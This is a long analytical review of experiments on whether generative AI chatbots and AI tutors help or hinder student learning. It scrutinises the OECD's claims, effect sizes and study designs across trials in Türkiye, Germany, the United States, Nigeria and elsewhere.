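It shows that students did better work with prompts than they could do alone, but not that the help made them learn less. The University of Virginia's *Impact of AI Assistance on Student Agency*, a recommendation for teachers, goes too far in suggesting that AI inhibited these students' learning.

The evidence on effort is mixed. Students without support did not spend significantly less time on their reviews, which suggests they had not simply stopped trying. But they repeated themselves more, and reusing an old comment takes less thought than writing a new one.

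The checklist result does not show whether students lacked skill or effort. According to the abstract, the checklist partly filled the gap, while PsyPost describes the checklist group's reviews as similarly poor. If students knew how to write a good review and had only forgotten to check theirs, a reminder should have restored most of the quality, and on either account it did not. Students may have been unable to tell that their reviews were vague, since a checklist doesn't identify the problems in a particular review, or they may have ignored it.

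In *AI assistance in peer feedback provision*, only 9% of an AI's suggestions led students to revise their feedback. In *AI-prompted peer feedback*, students who had an AI coach wrote worse feedback than those without one, with fewer reflective questions and less attention to the criteria. Some said they had put the coach's approval above their own judgement.

### Learning Python with ordinary ChatGPT

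*AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) reports two laboratory experiments at a German university that included a group with no AI help at any stage. Most of the students had never used Python. They took a 20-question test, had 45 minutes to study 24 short lessons, each with a practice question, and then took a similar test. The researchers randomly chose which students could use ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, while studying. Nobody could use it during the tests, and students earned €1 for each question they solved on the second test.

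The first experiment had 107 students, and the laboratory's computers blocked copying and pasting, which the researchers had not intended. Three weeks later, they repeated the experiment with 69 new students and enabled copying and pasting.

| Average number of questions solved | First experiment, no AI | First experiment, ChatGPT | Second experiment, no AI | Second experiment, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
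| Test before studying (of 20) | 3.1 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Practice (of 24) | 15.1 | 16.3 | 14.3 | 18.0 |
| Test after studying (of 20) | 7.9 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 8.8 |
| Gain between tests | 4.8 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 5.0 |

ChatGPT users gained slightly more in both experiments, but the differences could be due to chance. The margin of error, calculated from the published standard deviations, is about 1.3 questions in the first experiment and 1.7 in the second. ChatGPT may have helped students moderately, made no difference or slightly reduced their learning.

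The OECD correctly reports that Lehmann and colleagues found no overall effect, but it calls the tool a "ChatGPT-based tutor". It was an ordinary chatbot that gave solutions on request, because the researchers wanted to study unrestricted use. This matters for the OECD's warning because students used a general-purpose chatbot without a teacher's guidance, and the researchers found no loss on a test straight afterwards.

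### More topics or better understanding?

Lehmann and colleagues also looked at what students asked ChatGPT for. They call a request for the solution to an exercise substitution, because ChatGPT replaces the student's own work. Asking what a Python function does, by contrast, complements that work. Requests for solutions made up 42% of messages in the first experiment and 64% in the second, when students could paste. In the second experiment, 42% of the requests for solutions came before the student had attempted the exercise.

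Among students with ChatGPT, those who could copy and paste solved 1.7 more practice questions than those who could not. But they solved 1.4 fewer test questions than students who had made the same progress in practice. The researchers think the students who could copy and paste covered more topics but understood each one less. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so overall test scores hardly differed.

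The trade-off depends on how the researchers measured coverage and understanding. They counted a topic as covered if the student submitted a correct answer to its practice question, even if ChatGPT had written the answer. They estimated understanding from test scores, after adjusting for the number of practice questions solved.

Suppose one student solves 12 practice questions, while another solves 12 and copies four more. Both then solve the same eight questions on the test. By this method, the second student would be counted as covering more topics but understanding each one less, although both have shown the same knowledge. "Topics covered" is therefore closer to a measure of assisted performance than of learning.

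The benefit of asking for explanations is similarly limited. Among students who had made equal progress in practice, each request for an explanation was associated with a test score about a quarter of a question higher. Without adjusting for progress in practice, there was no association between requests and scores. The OECD says that students who used the chatbot to complement their learning "gained deeper understanding", but does not mention that they did no better overall.

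### Who gained from access?

The OECD also reports that ChatGPT widened the gap between students with high and low prior knowledge. Students who scored above the median on the first test solved about 2.6 more questions on the second if they had ChatGPT. Access made almost no difference to the other students' final scores.

The gap therefore widened because stronger students gained, not because weaker ones did worse on the test. Lehmann and colleagues say that students with less prior knowledge learned less with ChatGPT, but only their estimate of understanding shows this. The ChatGPT users also happened to start slightly ahead, and this analysis adjusted for whether students started in the upper or lower half, but not for their exact starting scores. In the Turkish trial, the exam loss did not clearly depend on previous grades.

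Only access to ChatGPT was random, so the comparisons differ in how much they can show about cause:

| Comparison | Did chance decide? | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or no AI | Yes, within each experiment | No significant difference in learning |
| Copying and pasting on or off | No, the experiments took place three weeks apart | More practice questions solved, similar test scores |
| Asking for solutions or explanations | No, students chose | Explanations went with better estimated understanding |
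| High or low prior knowledge | Only for access within each half | Gains mainly in the stronger half |

The researchers had not planned the last three analyses. In a planned experiment, they could randomly assign students either a chatbot that only explains or one that also gives solutions.

Students with access also rated their learning about a third of a point higher on a five-point scale than their gains would predict. The Turkish students similarly failed to notice that they had done worse.

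Lehmann and colleagues found clearer signs of harm in homework from 113 students in two graduate programming courses in the Netherlands. They could not see who had used ChatGPT, so they measured how closely each answer resembled ChatGPT's solutions to the same question. Students whose earlier answers were more like ChatGPT's got lower grades on later questions.

Weaker students may have copied more. To check whether this explained the loss, the researchers used ChatGPT's outages, which changed students' access for reasons unrelated to their ability. They still found a loss. But ChatGPT was available again for the later homework, so those grades do not come from an unassisted test.

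The estimated effect is also so large that it is hard to believe, given that the average grade was 95 out of 100. Taken literally, it means that a student who submitted ten answers identical to ChatGPT's would score 60 points lower on every later question than a student whose ten answers didn't resemble ChatGPT's at all.

### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 people who could already program use Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. The research was part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which develops AI models that write code.

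Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and were told to finish as fast as possible. Everyone could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete code. All participants then took a 14-question quiz without AI. It covered reading code, debugging (finding errors in a program) and the ideas behind the library.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, an effect size of −0.74. The groups were small, so the range of plausible effects is wide, from about −0.2 to −1.3. Anthropic's own summary describes the result as a decrease in "mastery", which is a strong word because the quiz was taken within the hour.

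Shen and Tamkin give the loss as 17%, but 4.15 points is 15% of the points available. The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* reported that the AI group scored 17% worse than the control group, which would be a percentage of the control group's score, not of the points available. The averages in that article, about 50% and 65%, would make the AI group's score roughly 23% lower. The Turkish trial also reported a 17% figure, but this is a coincidence.

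Participants with the AI assistant took about 23 minutes and those without it about 25, a difference that was not statistically significant. Everyone with the assistant finished both tasks, but four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second.

People without AI made a median of three errors while they worked, compared with one for people with AI. Their advantage on the quiz was largest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people learned by fixing their errors. This fits the theory of desirable difficulties, but the researchers did not test this explanation by varying the number of errors.

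### Six ways to use the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups:

| How people used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly fix or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
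| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Contractor and Reyes found a similar contrast between students who used ChatGPT as a tutor and those who had it write their essays. In both studies people chose how to use AI, so those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or better programmers. Each group also had only two to seven people, so one unusual person could change its average considerably.

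The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about the same as the average person without AI. Asking questions may therefore have prevented the loss without producing a gain, much as GPT Tutor did in Türkiye. The people who repeatedly had AI fix their code took the longest and scored the lowest, so time on a task is a poor guide to the effort that leads to learning.

People without AI correctly reported learning more, and some AI users said they felt lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. These programmers may have judged their own knowledge more accurately than the Turkish students did.

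The conditions may have encouraged people to hand over the work to the AI. Participants received $150 regardless of how well they did, and many would have had no reason to use Trio again. An employee who needed the library the next day might ask more questions.

*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) describes an experiment that tests whether beginners can repair a program, which a quiz doesn't show. The beginners first build a program with AI, and one group has to explain the AI's code before adding it. The researchers then take away the AI, put a fault into each person's code and give them 30 minutes to fix it.

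*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) provides some evidence over a longer period. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records looked more like AI use improved more slowly, but this was not true of those on the rosters of two major competitions. The study did not randomly assign AI use, so differences in motivation could explain part of these patterns.

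### Fractions, reading and the skip button

Liu and colleagues asked whether people also become less willing to try. They recruited 1,222 American adults online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. They measured persistence by how often people skipped a problem, and did not report how long people kept working on one.

In the first experiment, participants were given 15 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. A randomly chosen group could use GPT-5 for the first 12. The chatbot already had each problem and its solution, so people could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then lost access without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

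The second experiment repeated this with more people and a short test at the start. The third used reading questions from SAT practice materials, and the researchers also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, because that was too soon for anyone to have read the text.

The table shows what people did on the final three problems. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the shares solved and skipped.

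| Experiment and group | Solved | Skipped | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fractions experiment, AI removed | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| First fractions experiment, never had AI | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| Second fractions experiment, AI removed | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| Second fractions experiment, never had AI | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| Reading, AI removed | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| Reading, never had AI | 89% | 1% | 10% |

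People who had lost the chatbot solved significantly fewer problems in all three experiments. The evidence that they also skipped more problems is weaker, because the difference in the second and largest experiment, roughly one extra skipped problem for every ten people, was not significant.

The first experiment probably exaggerates the loss. Liu and colleagues left out people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but someone who could not do fractions could pass this check by copying from GPT-5. In all, they excluded 26% of the comparison group and only 3% of the AI group, so the comparison group lost more of its weakest members.

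In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a test that everyone took before getting any help. The loss shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (an effect size of −0.20). This estimate is more reliable, and it is close to the −0.19 in the Turkish exam.

The Turkish trial did not establish whether GPT-4's mistakes caused part of the harm. In these experiments, GPT-5 had the correct solutions and gave them on request, and people still did worse afterwards. AI help can therefore hurt later performance even when its answers are correct, at least on a test taken within minutes.

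Another weakness is that the researchers could only ask the comparison group not to use AI. When Shen and Tamkin piloted their experiment online, about a quarter to a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. If some of Liu's comparison group did the same, that group's scores were too high, which made the loss look larger than it was. Shen and Tamkin later moved to another platform and checked screen recordings.

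### Did getting answers make people give up?

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used the chatbot mainly to get answers, 27% for hints or clarification, and 12% not at all. Those who got answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people who never had access.

Liu and colleagues say that these differences are not necessarily causal. For example, people who ignored the chatbot solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the group without access, although neither group had used AI. The most likely reason is that people who turn down help tend to be more skilled or more determined. The groups scored similarly on the first test, but it had only three easy problems and may well have missed such differences.

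Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel slower and harder than it should, and that people who do not work through problems never find out what they are capable of. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments did not test either. Skipping a problem can also be sensible when a right answer earns nothing.

The paper's introduction warns against taking the results as broad evidence about all tasks, but its discussion of the reading experiment calls reduced persistence "a general consequence of AI-assisted problem solving". Three short experiments, one of which showed no significant difference in skipping, do not support such a general claim.

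### Unable or unwilling?

A low score can mean that people lack a skill or that they have it and aren't trying. In Liu's experiments, skipping accounts for at most about half of the loss, even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped. The rest comes from wrong answers, but some of these may have been careless guesses, so they don't prove a lack of skill.

It also matters whether the skill was new. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes using existing skills from forming new ones. Adults who do fractions are mostly using something they learned at school, and ten minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to make them forget it. A simpler explanation for the gap in scores is that the comparison group had just refreshed its memory by doing a dozen problems. Shen and Tamkin's participants had never used Trio, so their lower scores are better evidence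 that people failed to learn something new.

| Study | Measure after help ended | Includes people who never had help? | Best reading of a poor result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darvishi and colleagues | Quality of reviews over four weeks | No | Dependence on prompts, through lack of skill or care |
| Lehmann and colleagues, laboratory | Python problems, with pay for each right answer | Yes | Less learning, but they found no overall loss |
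| Shen and Tamkin | Quiz on a new library, with flat pay | Yes | Less learning of a new skill |
| Liu and colleagues | Three problems and skips, with flat pay | Yes | Less practice, less willingness to try, or both |

Differences in how participants were paid may explain some of the disagreement between the experiments. Lehmann and colleagues rewarded right answers on the test and found no loss. Two experiments that paid a flat fee, one by Shen and Tamkin and one by Liu and colleagues, found a loss. Contractor and Reyes offered lottery tickets for correct answers and found a gain. But the experiments also differed in subject, participants and chatbot. The Turkish students did worse even in an exam that counted towards their grades, so low motivation is unlikely to explain every loss.

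How a teacher should respond depends on which explanation is right. Students who were only reluctant to work without help might recover after a break or before an important exam, while students who had never learned the material would need to study it again. Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of removing the chatbot, when frustration at losing it would be strongest. Darvishi's students wrote poorer reviews over four weeks, which is harder to explain by brief frustration, but they had lost a tool that alerted them when they needed to try harder.

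## Trials in which learning rose: tutoring tools and guided use of chatbots

The OECD's second claim is that students can learn more with AI when the tool is designed to teach or a lesson is planned around it. In its blog post, the OECD says that tools built for learning "show more promise" than general-purpose ones, and that education systems should preferably support them. Its main evidence comes from trials in the United States and Nigeria, and researchers published several more in 2026.

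These results depend heavily on what the comparison group did. If pupils who stay after school for extra lessons with a chatbot do better than pupils who go home, the lessons might have worked just as well without the chatbot.

### An AI physics tutor against a good class

In autumn 2023, Kestin and colleagues tested an AI tutor with 194 students in an introductory physics course at Harvard. The experiment covered a lesson on surface tension and, a week later, one on fluid flow. The researchers randomly assigned some students to work at home with the tutor in the first week while the others went to class, and the groups swapped in the second week. Because every student tries both ways of learning in this crossover design, the result depends less on whether one group happens to be better at physics.

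The class was a demanding comparison because it used active learning, in which students worked on problems together and got feedback before the lecturer explained anything. Students at home did the same activities with an AI tutor that ran on ChatGPT. According to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*, Kestin gave the tutor the correct solutions and the feedback notes for the class. He and his colleagues told it to write only a few sentences at a time, reveal one step per message and encourage students to try a problem before seeing the answer. Because it could eventually show the answer, it was less strict than GPT Tutor in the Turkish trial, which was never supposed to give a full solution.

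Students took short tests just before and just after each lesson. The median score afterwards was 4.5 points with the tutor and 3.5 in class. Students with the tutor spent a median of 49 minutes on the lesson, compared with about 60 in class.

The tests came too soon to show retention. The home sessions were scheduled and supervised over Zoom, so the experiment does not show how much students would learn if they chose when to open the tutor. No group used ordinary ChatGPT, so the experiment cannot show that the tutor's teaching instructions caused the gain. Students at home also worked alone and at their own pace, which may have helped.

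Kestin does not want the tutor to replace classes. He told KQED that it would be best used to introduce a topic before class. He also said that in early homework tests it seemed to help with basic problems but not advanced ones.

### Why the OECD gives two effect sizes

Chapter 1 of the OECD report gives the effect of the Harvard tutor as 0.63 standard deviations, while chapter 2 gives 0.73 to 1.3. Both estimates come from Kestin and colleagues, who analysed the same scores in two ways.

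The lower figure compares average scores. The blog post *AI tutoring vs. active learning in physics* (2025) also takes it from the 2024 preprint. The higher range comes from quantile regression, according to Shimabukuro (2025), a review written with help from the AI model Claude. Quantile regression compares the groups at chosen points in the ranking of scores, such as the middle student. Kestin and colleagues used it because some students got nearly full marks. The test could not show how much more these students had learned, so the difference in averages may be too small.

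Kestin and colleagues published their data, and a statistics blog used it to check their results in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning: a re-analysis* (2026). The tutor's advantage was almost the same at the median (0.70 points) as on average (0.69). High scores therefore seem to have distorted the average very little, which makes 0.63 the safer estimate of the effect. That is still large by the OECD's convention.

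The claim that students learned more than twice as much with the tutor is less reliable. Kestin and colleagues subtracted 2.75, the median score of all students before the lessons, from each group's median score afterwards. This gave gains of 1.75 points with the tutor and 0.75 in class. When the re-analysis calculated each student's own gain, the median was 1.58 points with the tutor and 1.21 in class, or about 30% more with the tutor.

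The note under the OECD's chart lists 316 participants, but that is the number of test records. Of the 194 students, 122 (63%) had results for both lessons, 52 had no result for the tutor, and 20 had none for the class. If less motivated students were more likely to miss the session at home, the tutor would look more effective than it was. But among students with both results, the tutor's advantage was still 0.61 points, so the missing results explain little of it.

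### After-school sessions in Nigeria

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a World Bank trial in nine public secondary schools in Benin City. Students aged about 15 could volunteer for an after-school English programme, and a lottery decided who got a place. The programme offered twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks in June and July 2024.

Students worked in pairs at a computer with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that ran on GPT-4. Each session covered a topic from the school's English curriculum. A teacher provided the first prompt, then walked around to keep students on task while the pairs talked freely with the chatbot. At the end, students discussed what they had learned.

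The control group had only its normal school lessons. Students with a place in the after-school programme were also offered up to 18 extra hours of English, with a teacher's attention, a partner and a chatbot, so the trial cannot separate the chatbot's effect from the effects of the rest. Isolating it would have required a third group with the same sessions, teachers and topics, but with textbooks instead of Copilot.

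All students then took the same multiple-choice test on paper. The table shows how much better the students with a place did, including those who missed sessions.

| Outcome | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Whole test | 0.31 |
| English questions | 0.24 |
| Questions about AI | 0.31 |
| Questions about digital skills | 0.14 |
| School's own English exam | 0.21 |

The OECD reports only the first figure, which covers the whole test, including questions about AI. The programme had taught that topic, and the control group's lessons presumably had not. The effect on English, which De Simone and colleagues name as their main outcome, is smaller but still medium by the OECD's convention. The school exam result is the most convincing, because the school set the exam independently and it covered much more material than the twelve sessions. It suggests that students learned something they could use beyond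 the exercises.

Many students missed the final test, especially in the control group. Of those with a place, 64% took it (422 of 657), compared with 50% of the control group (337 of 671). The students who took it had similar earlier grades in both groups. Those with a place were slightly ahead, and De Simone and colleagues adjusted for this. They could not adjust for differences in motivation, and it is unclear whether the missing students made the effect look larger or smaller.

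They also estimate that a full school year of sessions would raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations. This assumes that every extra session would help as much as the early ones, which six weeks of data cannot establish. Programmes with human tutors raise scores by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, according to *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026).

Chapter 1 of the OECD report presents the Nigerian trial as evidence that a general-purpose chatbot can help when teachers guide its use. But the prompts told Copilot to act as a tutor and help students learn instead of just giving answers. By the OECD's definition, such instructions can turn a general-purpose model into an educational tool. The trial therefore fits both of the OECD's categories and is poor evidence for choosing between them.

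The OECD also cites an Indonesian study in which students prepared speeches in English using either ChatGPT or a search engine. Both groups followed a script for working together, so they were taught more similarly than the groups in the Nigerian study. The ChatGPT group improved more at argumentation, but it had also been taught how to write prompts.

### AI advice for human tutors

In the Tutor CoPilot trial, pupils learned mathematics by exchanging messages with a human tutor, not with an AI. Some tutors could click a button to get suggested replies. For example, if a pupil made a mistake, the tutor might get a question to send instead of the answer. Chapter 1 of the OECD report says that the developers finetuned GPT-4 to produce these suggestions. But *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes asking experienced teachers to think aloud and turning their reasoning into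 instructions for the model.

The trial ran for about seven weeks in spring 2024 in a school district in the southern United States. It randomly assigned 783 tutors to work with or without the tool. The 1,013 pupils were in grades 3 to 6 and had scored below the expected level for their grade. The OECD gives higher numbers, 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils, which match an earlier version of the paper.

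Each lesson ended with an "exit ticket", a short test that pupils had to pass before moving to the next topic. Pupils passed in 66% of sessions when their tutor had the tool and 62% when the tutor did not. Wang and colleagues counted pupils who did not attempt the test as not passing. Among those who attempted it, the difference was 3 percentage points.

The OECD's two accounts of which tutors benefited most contradict each other:

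| Tutors | Passed without the tool | Passed with the tool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-rated third | 56% | 65% | 9 points |
| Least experienced third | 61% | 68% | 7 points |

Chapter 2 of the OECD report correctly attributes the 9-point gain to pupils of lower-rated tutors. Chapter 1 swaps this figure with the 7-point gain for pupils of inexperienced tutors, and Cormann's editorial also attributes the 9 points to inexperienced tutors. A tutoring company that relied on chapter 1 might give the tool to its newest tutors first, although pupils of lower-rated tutors gained more. The difference is small, however, and both groups benefited.

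This trial isolates the effect of AI better than the trials at Harvard and in Nigeria, because pupils in both groups had the same kind of tutoring. Tutors with the tool had some extra training in using it, but Wang and colleagues expect this made little difference. The tool also seems to have changed how tutors taught. Those with access more often asked pupils to explain their reasoning, while the others more often gave general praise, such as "Good job".

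Evidence of lasting learning is weaker. Pupils took the exit ticket at the end of the same session, and Wang and colleagues found no significant gain on the end-of-year mathematics test. The trial was not well suited to finding one, because pupils could get a different tutor each time and often alternated between tutors with and without the tool. The researchers roughly estimate that a full year with the tool might raise test scores by 0.024 standard deviations, a very small gain.

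The trial also leaves open whether the tutors learned anything, because Wang and colleagues did not take the tool away to see whether the tutors kept asking better questions. Tutors could come to depend on the suggested replies, as the students in the peer-feedback trial depended on their prompts.

### Better stories and better essay grades

Two of the OECD's positive examples measure finished work. One is Doshi and Hauser's experiment with story ideas from AI, which did not later test the writers without AI. According to the OECD, writers who could get up to five ideas wrote the most creative stories, but stories by people with AI ideas were more alike. Each idea was three sentences long and each story eight, so an idea could provide much of the plot.

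The other example is JeepyTA, an AI teaching assistant at an American university. Among other things, it comments on students' essay drafts using their teachers' instructions and marking criteria. The OECD reports that the share of students earning top grades on essay assignments rose from about 64% to 95% with this feedback. The researchers who developed JeepyTA also wrote the OECD's chapter about it.

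If the tool comments on a draft using the teacher's grading criteria, students can raise their grades by correcting whatever it mentions. Some will learn to notice these problems themselves and others will wait for the tool to find them next time, but their grades would look the same.

The OECD says the JeepyTA result shows better "revision quality", which is a fair description of a gain in performance. The phrase would mislead only readers who counted the result among the trials in which learning rose. A fair test of learning would compare students who had used JeepyTA with students who had not, on a new essay that they all wrote without it.

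### A programming course that assumed students would use ChatGPT

Kosar and colleagues changed the course instead of the chatbot. They taught programming to beginners at a Slovenian university and expected that students would use ChatGPT for their homework. The OECD describes three changes:

- They set homework that a chatbot could not complete directly.
- Students had to explain their programs aloud in lab sessions and answer questions about them.
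- The mid-term exams were on paper and tested understanding of concepts.

Students with and without access to ChatGPT had similar results. The OECD cites this as an example of how teachers can adapt so that students still learn.

The changes make sense, because a student who has copied a program will struggle to explain it. But both groups took the redesigned course, so the comparison shows the effect of access to ChatGPT, not the redesign. To show that the redesign protected learning, the researchers would also have needed students with ChatGPT in the old course. Kosar's students might have learned just as much in the old course, since access to ChatGPT made no significant difference in the Python experiments by Lehmann and colleagues either.

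### Two years of Khanmigo

In August 2026, Oreopoulos and Low published a two-year trial of Khanmigo in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, which provided evidence on the tool that Gašević and Yan had lacked. Khanmigo is a good test of the OECD's advice because its developers designed it to ask guiding questions and withhold answers.

The pupils had scored below the expected level in mathematics and already attended remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes a day. Within each school, some grades were randomly assigned to spend these sessions on Khan Academy exercises with Khanmigo available. Pupils in the other grades kept their usual sessions, which in 14 of the 18 schools included other practice software. Unlike in Nigeria, both groups were already scheduled for the same kind of extra teaching.

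Over a school year, pupils in the Khanmigo grades gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more on the district's regular mathematics test. This average includes pupils who left the remedial sessions as their scores improved. For pupils who took part throughout the second year, the estimated effect is 0.14 standard deviations. These effects are small by the OECD's convention, but the programme cost about $15 per pupil per year.

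The gain probably came mostly from doing more exercises. Pupils in the Khanmigo grades spent about 30 more minutes a week on Khan Academy than the others. Other researchers had earlier estimated how much pupils learn from an hour on Khan Academy without AI, and their estimates are close to the Tennessee results. Oreopoulos and Low write that "nothing in the achievement data requires the AI tutor to explain it". The earlier estimates did not come from a randomised trial, though, so Khanmigo may have contributed to the gain.

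Pupils also rarely used Khanmigo. In the second year, 96% of pupils sent it at least one message, but the typical pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days. When the typical pupil made a mistake in an exercise session, they sent it a message only 17% of the time. Most messages were very short answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but this did not noticeably change how much pupils wrote.

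The Tennessee trial therefore shows what happens when schools make an AI tutor available, but is weaker evidence of what pupils learn when they use one seriously. Its pupils could do the exercises without the tutor, whereas the Harvard students worked through a whole lesson with theirs under supervision. Pupils who only want to finish may also be less inclined to use a tutor that withholds answers. Students with GPT Tutor in the Turkish trial could not switch to another chatbot, but pupils at home can.

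### Comparing the same software with and without AI

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) compared practice software with and without AI help. One of the researchers, Alp Sungu, also worked on the Turkish trial. More than 6,000 middle school pupils in the same Tennessee district practised one of two mathematics topics. Random assignment determined whether they had AI help and whether they had to show mastery of the material before moving on. A week later, they took a test on the topic they had practised and on material they had not.

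Pupils with AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but got more of them right. AI helped most after a mistake, when pupils needed fewer attempts to reach a correct answer.

The effects on the test a week later were much less clear. Oreopoulos and Low, describing what appears to be the same experiment, call them positive but small and imprecise. Pupils who had both AI help and the mastery requirement had the most encouraging results, but their gains were only marginally significant. Although the tool was designed to teach, pupils still improved more in practice than on the later test, which is a milder version of the gap the OECD describes for ordinary chatbots.

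Google DeepMind and the education company Eedi tested AI-assisted tutoring in five British secondary schools. When a pupil's answer revealed a misunderstanding, Eedi's platform opened a chat with a tutor. In some sessions a human tutor wrote the messages, and in others an AI model drafted them for a human tutor to check. Pupils from the AI sessions answered 66% of questions on the next topic correctly, compared with 61% for pupils from the human sessions. This suggests that supervised AI can teach about as well as a human tutor in a short exchange, but the researchers measured learning within the sessions and not weeks later.

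### Larger gains in Sierra Leone and a laboratory

Google DeepMind also ran a trial in Sierra Leone with Guided Learning, a teaching mode of its Gemini chatbot. The Context's *DeepMind's Sierra Leone RCT* (2026) reports that pupils with access scored 0.258 standard deviations higher in mathematics after eight weeks. The effect would probably be smaller elsewhere, according to the article, because the schools had few teaching resources and pupils started from a very low level.

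The Context also gives the gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress, and De Simone and colleagues convert their result into 1.5 to 2 years. These figures sound more impressive than the effect sizes because pupils in these schools normally progress slowly. The Sierra Leone conversion implies that pupils there usually gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year.

In both countries, pupils who were already doing well gained the most. In the Python experiments by Lehmann and colleagues, students with more prior knowledge also gained the most. AI tutoring can therefore raise the average and widen the gap between pupils. Tutor CoPilot, by contrast, helped the pupils of weaker tutors most.

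For *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke had 334 university students prepare for an economics exam in a laboratory and rewarded them for good results. Some students had only a textbook, while others also had a tutor based on GPT-4, either from the start or after ten minutes of reading. Access to the tutor raised exam scores by 0.23 standard deviations on average, and students did better with access from the start. This is evidence against the OECD's advice, drawn from the brain-recording study, that students should always think for themselves before they turn to AI. But reading a textbook is different from planning an essay, so the order may matter more for writing.

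*Does AI Change How Students Learn?* describes a smaller classroom experiment in which a teacher compared students with and without AI access over a semester. Those with access were more confident and took part more in class, but they did not do significantly better on supervised exams. The experiment had only 57 students, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### Is it the tool or the teaching?

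To show that schools should prefer educational tools to general-purpose chatbots, researchers need to compare the two. Most of the trials compared an AI tool with something else:

| Trial | Students with AI had | Comparison group had | Result on a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and colleagues | AI tutor at home | Active-learning class | +0.63 straight afterwards |
| De Simone and colleagues | Extra sessions with Copilot and a teacher | No extra sessions | +0.24 in English after six weeks |
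| Wang and colleagues | Human tutor with AI advice | Human tutor without it | +4 points in the same session |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Khan Academy with Khanmigo | Usual remedial sessions | +0.06 to 0.08 over a year |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues | Practice software with AI | Same software without AI | Small and uncertain after a week |
| Bastani and colleagues | GPT Tutor | Books and notes | No difference on the same day |
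| Contractor and Reyes | Ordinary ChatGPT | Web search without AI | +0.21 after a week |

Of the trials in the table, only the Turkish one also compared an educational tool with an ordinary chatbot. The lower exam grades with GPT Base are good evidence against giving pupils a chatbot that gives them solutions while they practise for an exam. But GPT Tutor may have avoided this loss partly because it had the correct answers, not only because of its teaching instructions.

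The effect sizes in the table cannot settle the question either. The Harvard tutor's effect is three times that of ordinary ChatGPT in the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, but the Harvard students took their test right after a lesson on the same material. The effect might have been much smaller a week later. The OECD's statement that educational tools "tend to show sustained improvements" still has little support, because the longest trial found a small gain that may not have come from the AI.

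The Middlebury students who gained from ordinary ChatGPT worked under supervision, as did the Harvard and Nigerian students, while the Tennessee pupils mostly ignored a tutor they didn't need to use. These trials differ in too many other ways to prove that how students used the tool mattered more than the tool itself, but they suggest that a school that buys an educational chatbot and changes nothing else should expect little improvement in learning.

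So far, the evidence for teaching carefully with either ordinary chatbots or educational tools is stronger than the evidence for generally preferring educational tools. The main exception is practice on problems that a chatbot can solve outright, where withholding solutions seems to prevent harm. An ordinary chatbot may be good enough for a first explanation of an unfamiliar topic.

A school system could test this by giving some classes an ordinary chatbot and others an educational one, both running on the same model and with the same correct solutions. In each group, teachers would plan lessons around the chatbot for half of the classes, and the other half would only have access to it. All pupils would take a test without AI several weeks later. If the educational tool helped more in both kinds of class, the OECD's preference would be justified. If pupils in the planned lessons did equally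 well with either chatbot, training teachers would be a better use of the money.

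## Reviews that pool many studies: large average gains, and doubts about what they measure

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies into one average, usually report clear gains from generative AI in education. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* lists six earlier ones, with average effect sizes for achievement or overall outcomes between 0.39 and 0.86, which are medium to large by the OECD's convention. An average can be large even if students learned nothing extra, so these results do not necessarily contradict the OECD's finding that the advantage of a chatbot disappears in exams.

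### How the averaging works

Researchers first convert each study's result to an effect size, usually Hedges' g, which corrects for small samples' tendency to exaggerate effects. For a trial with 60 pupils, the correction changes an effect of −0.50 to −0.49. The researchers then average the effects, giving more weight to more precise studies, which are usually the larger ones.

Suppose a review finds four equally precise studies:

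| Study | Could students use AI in the task that researchers scored? | Effect size |
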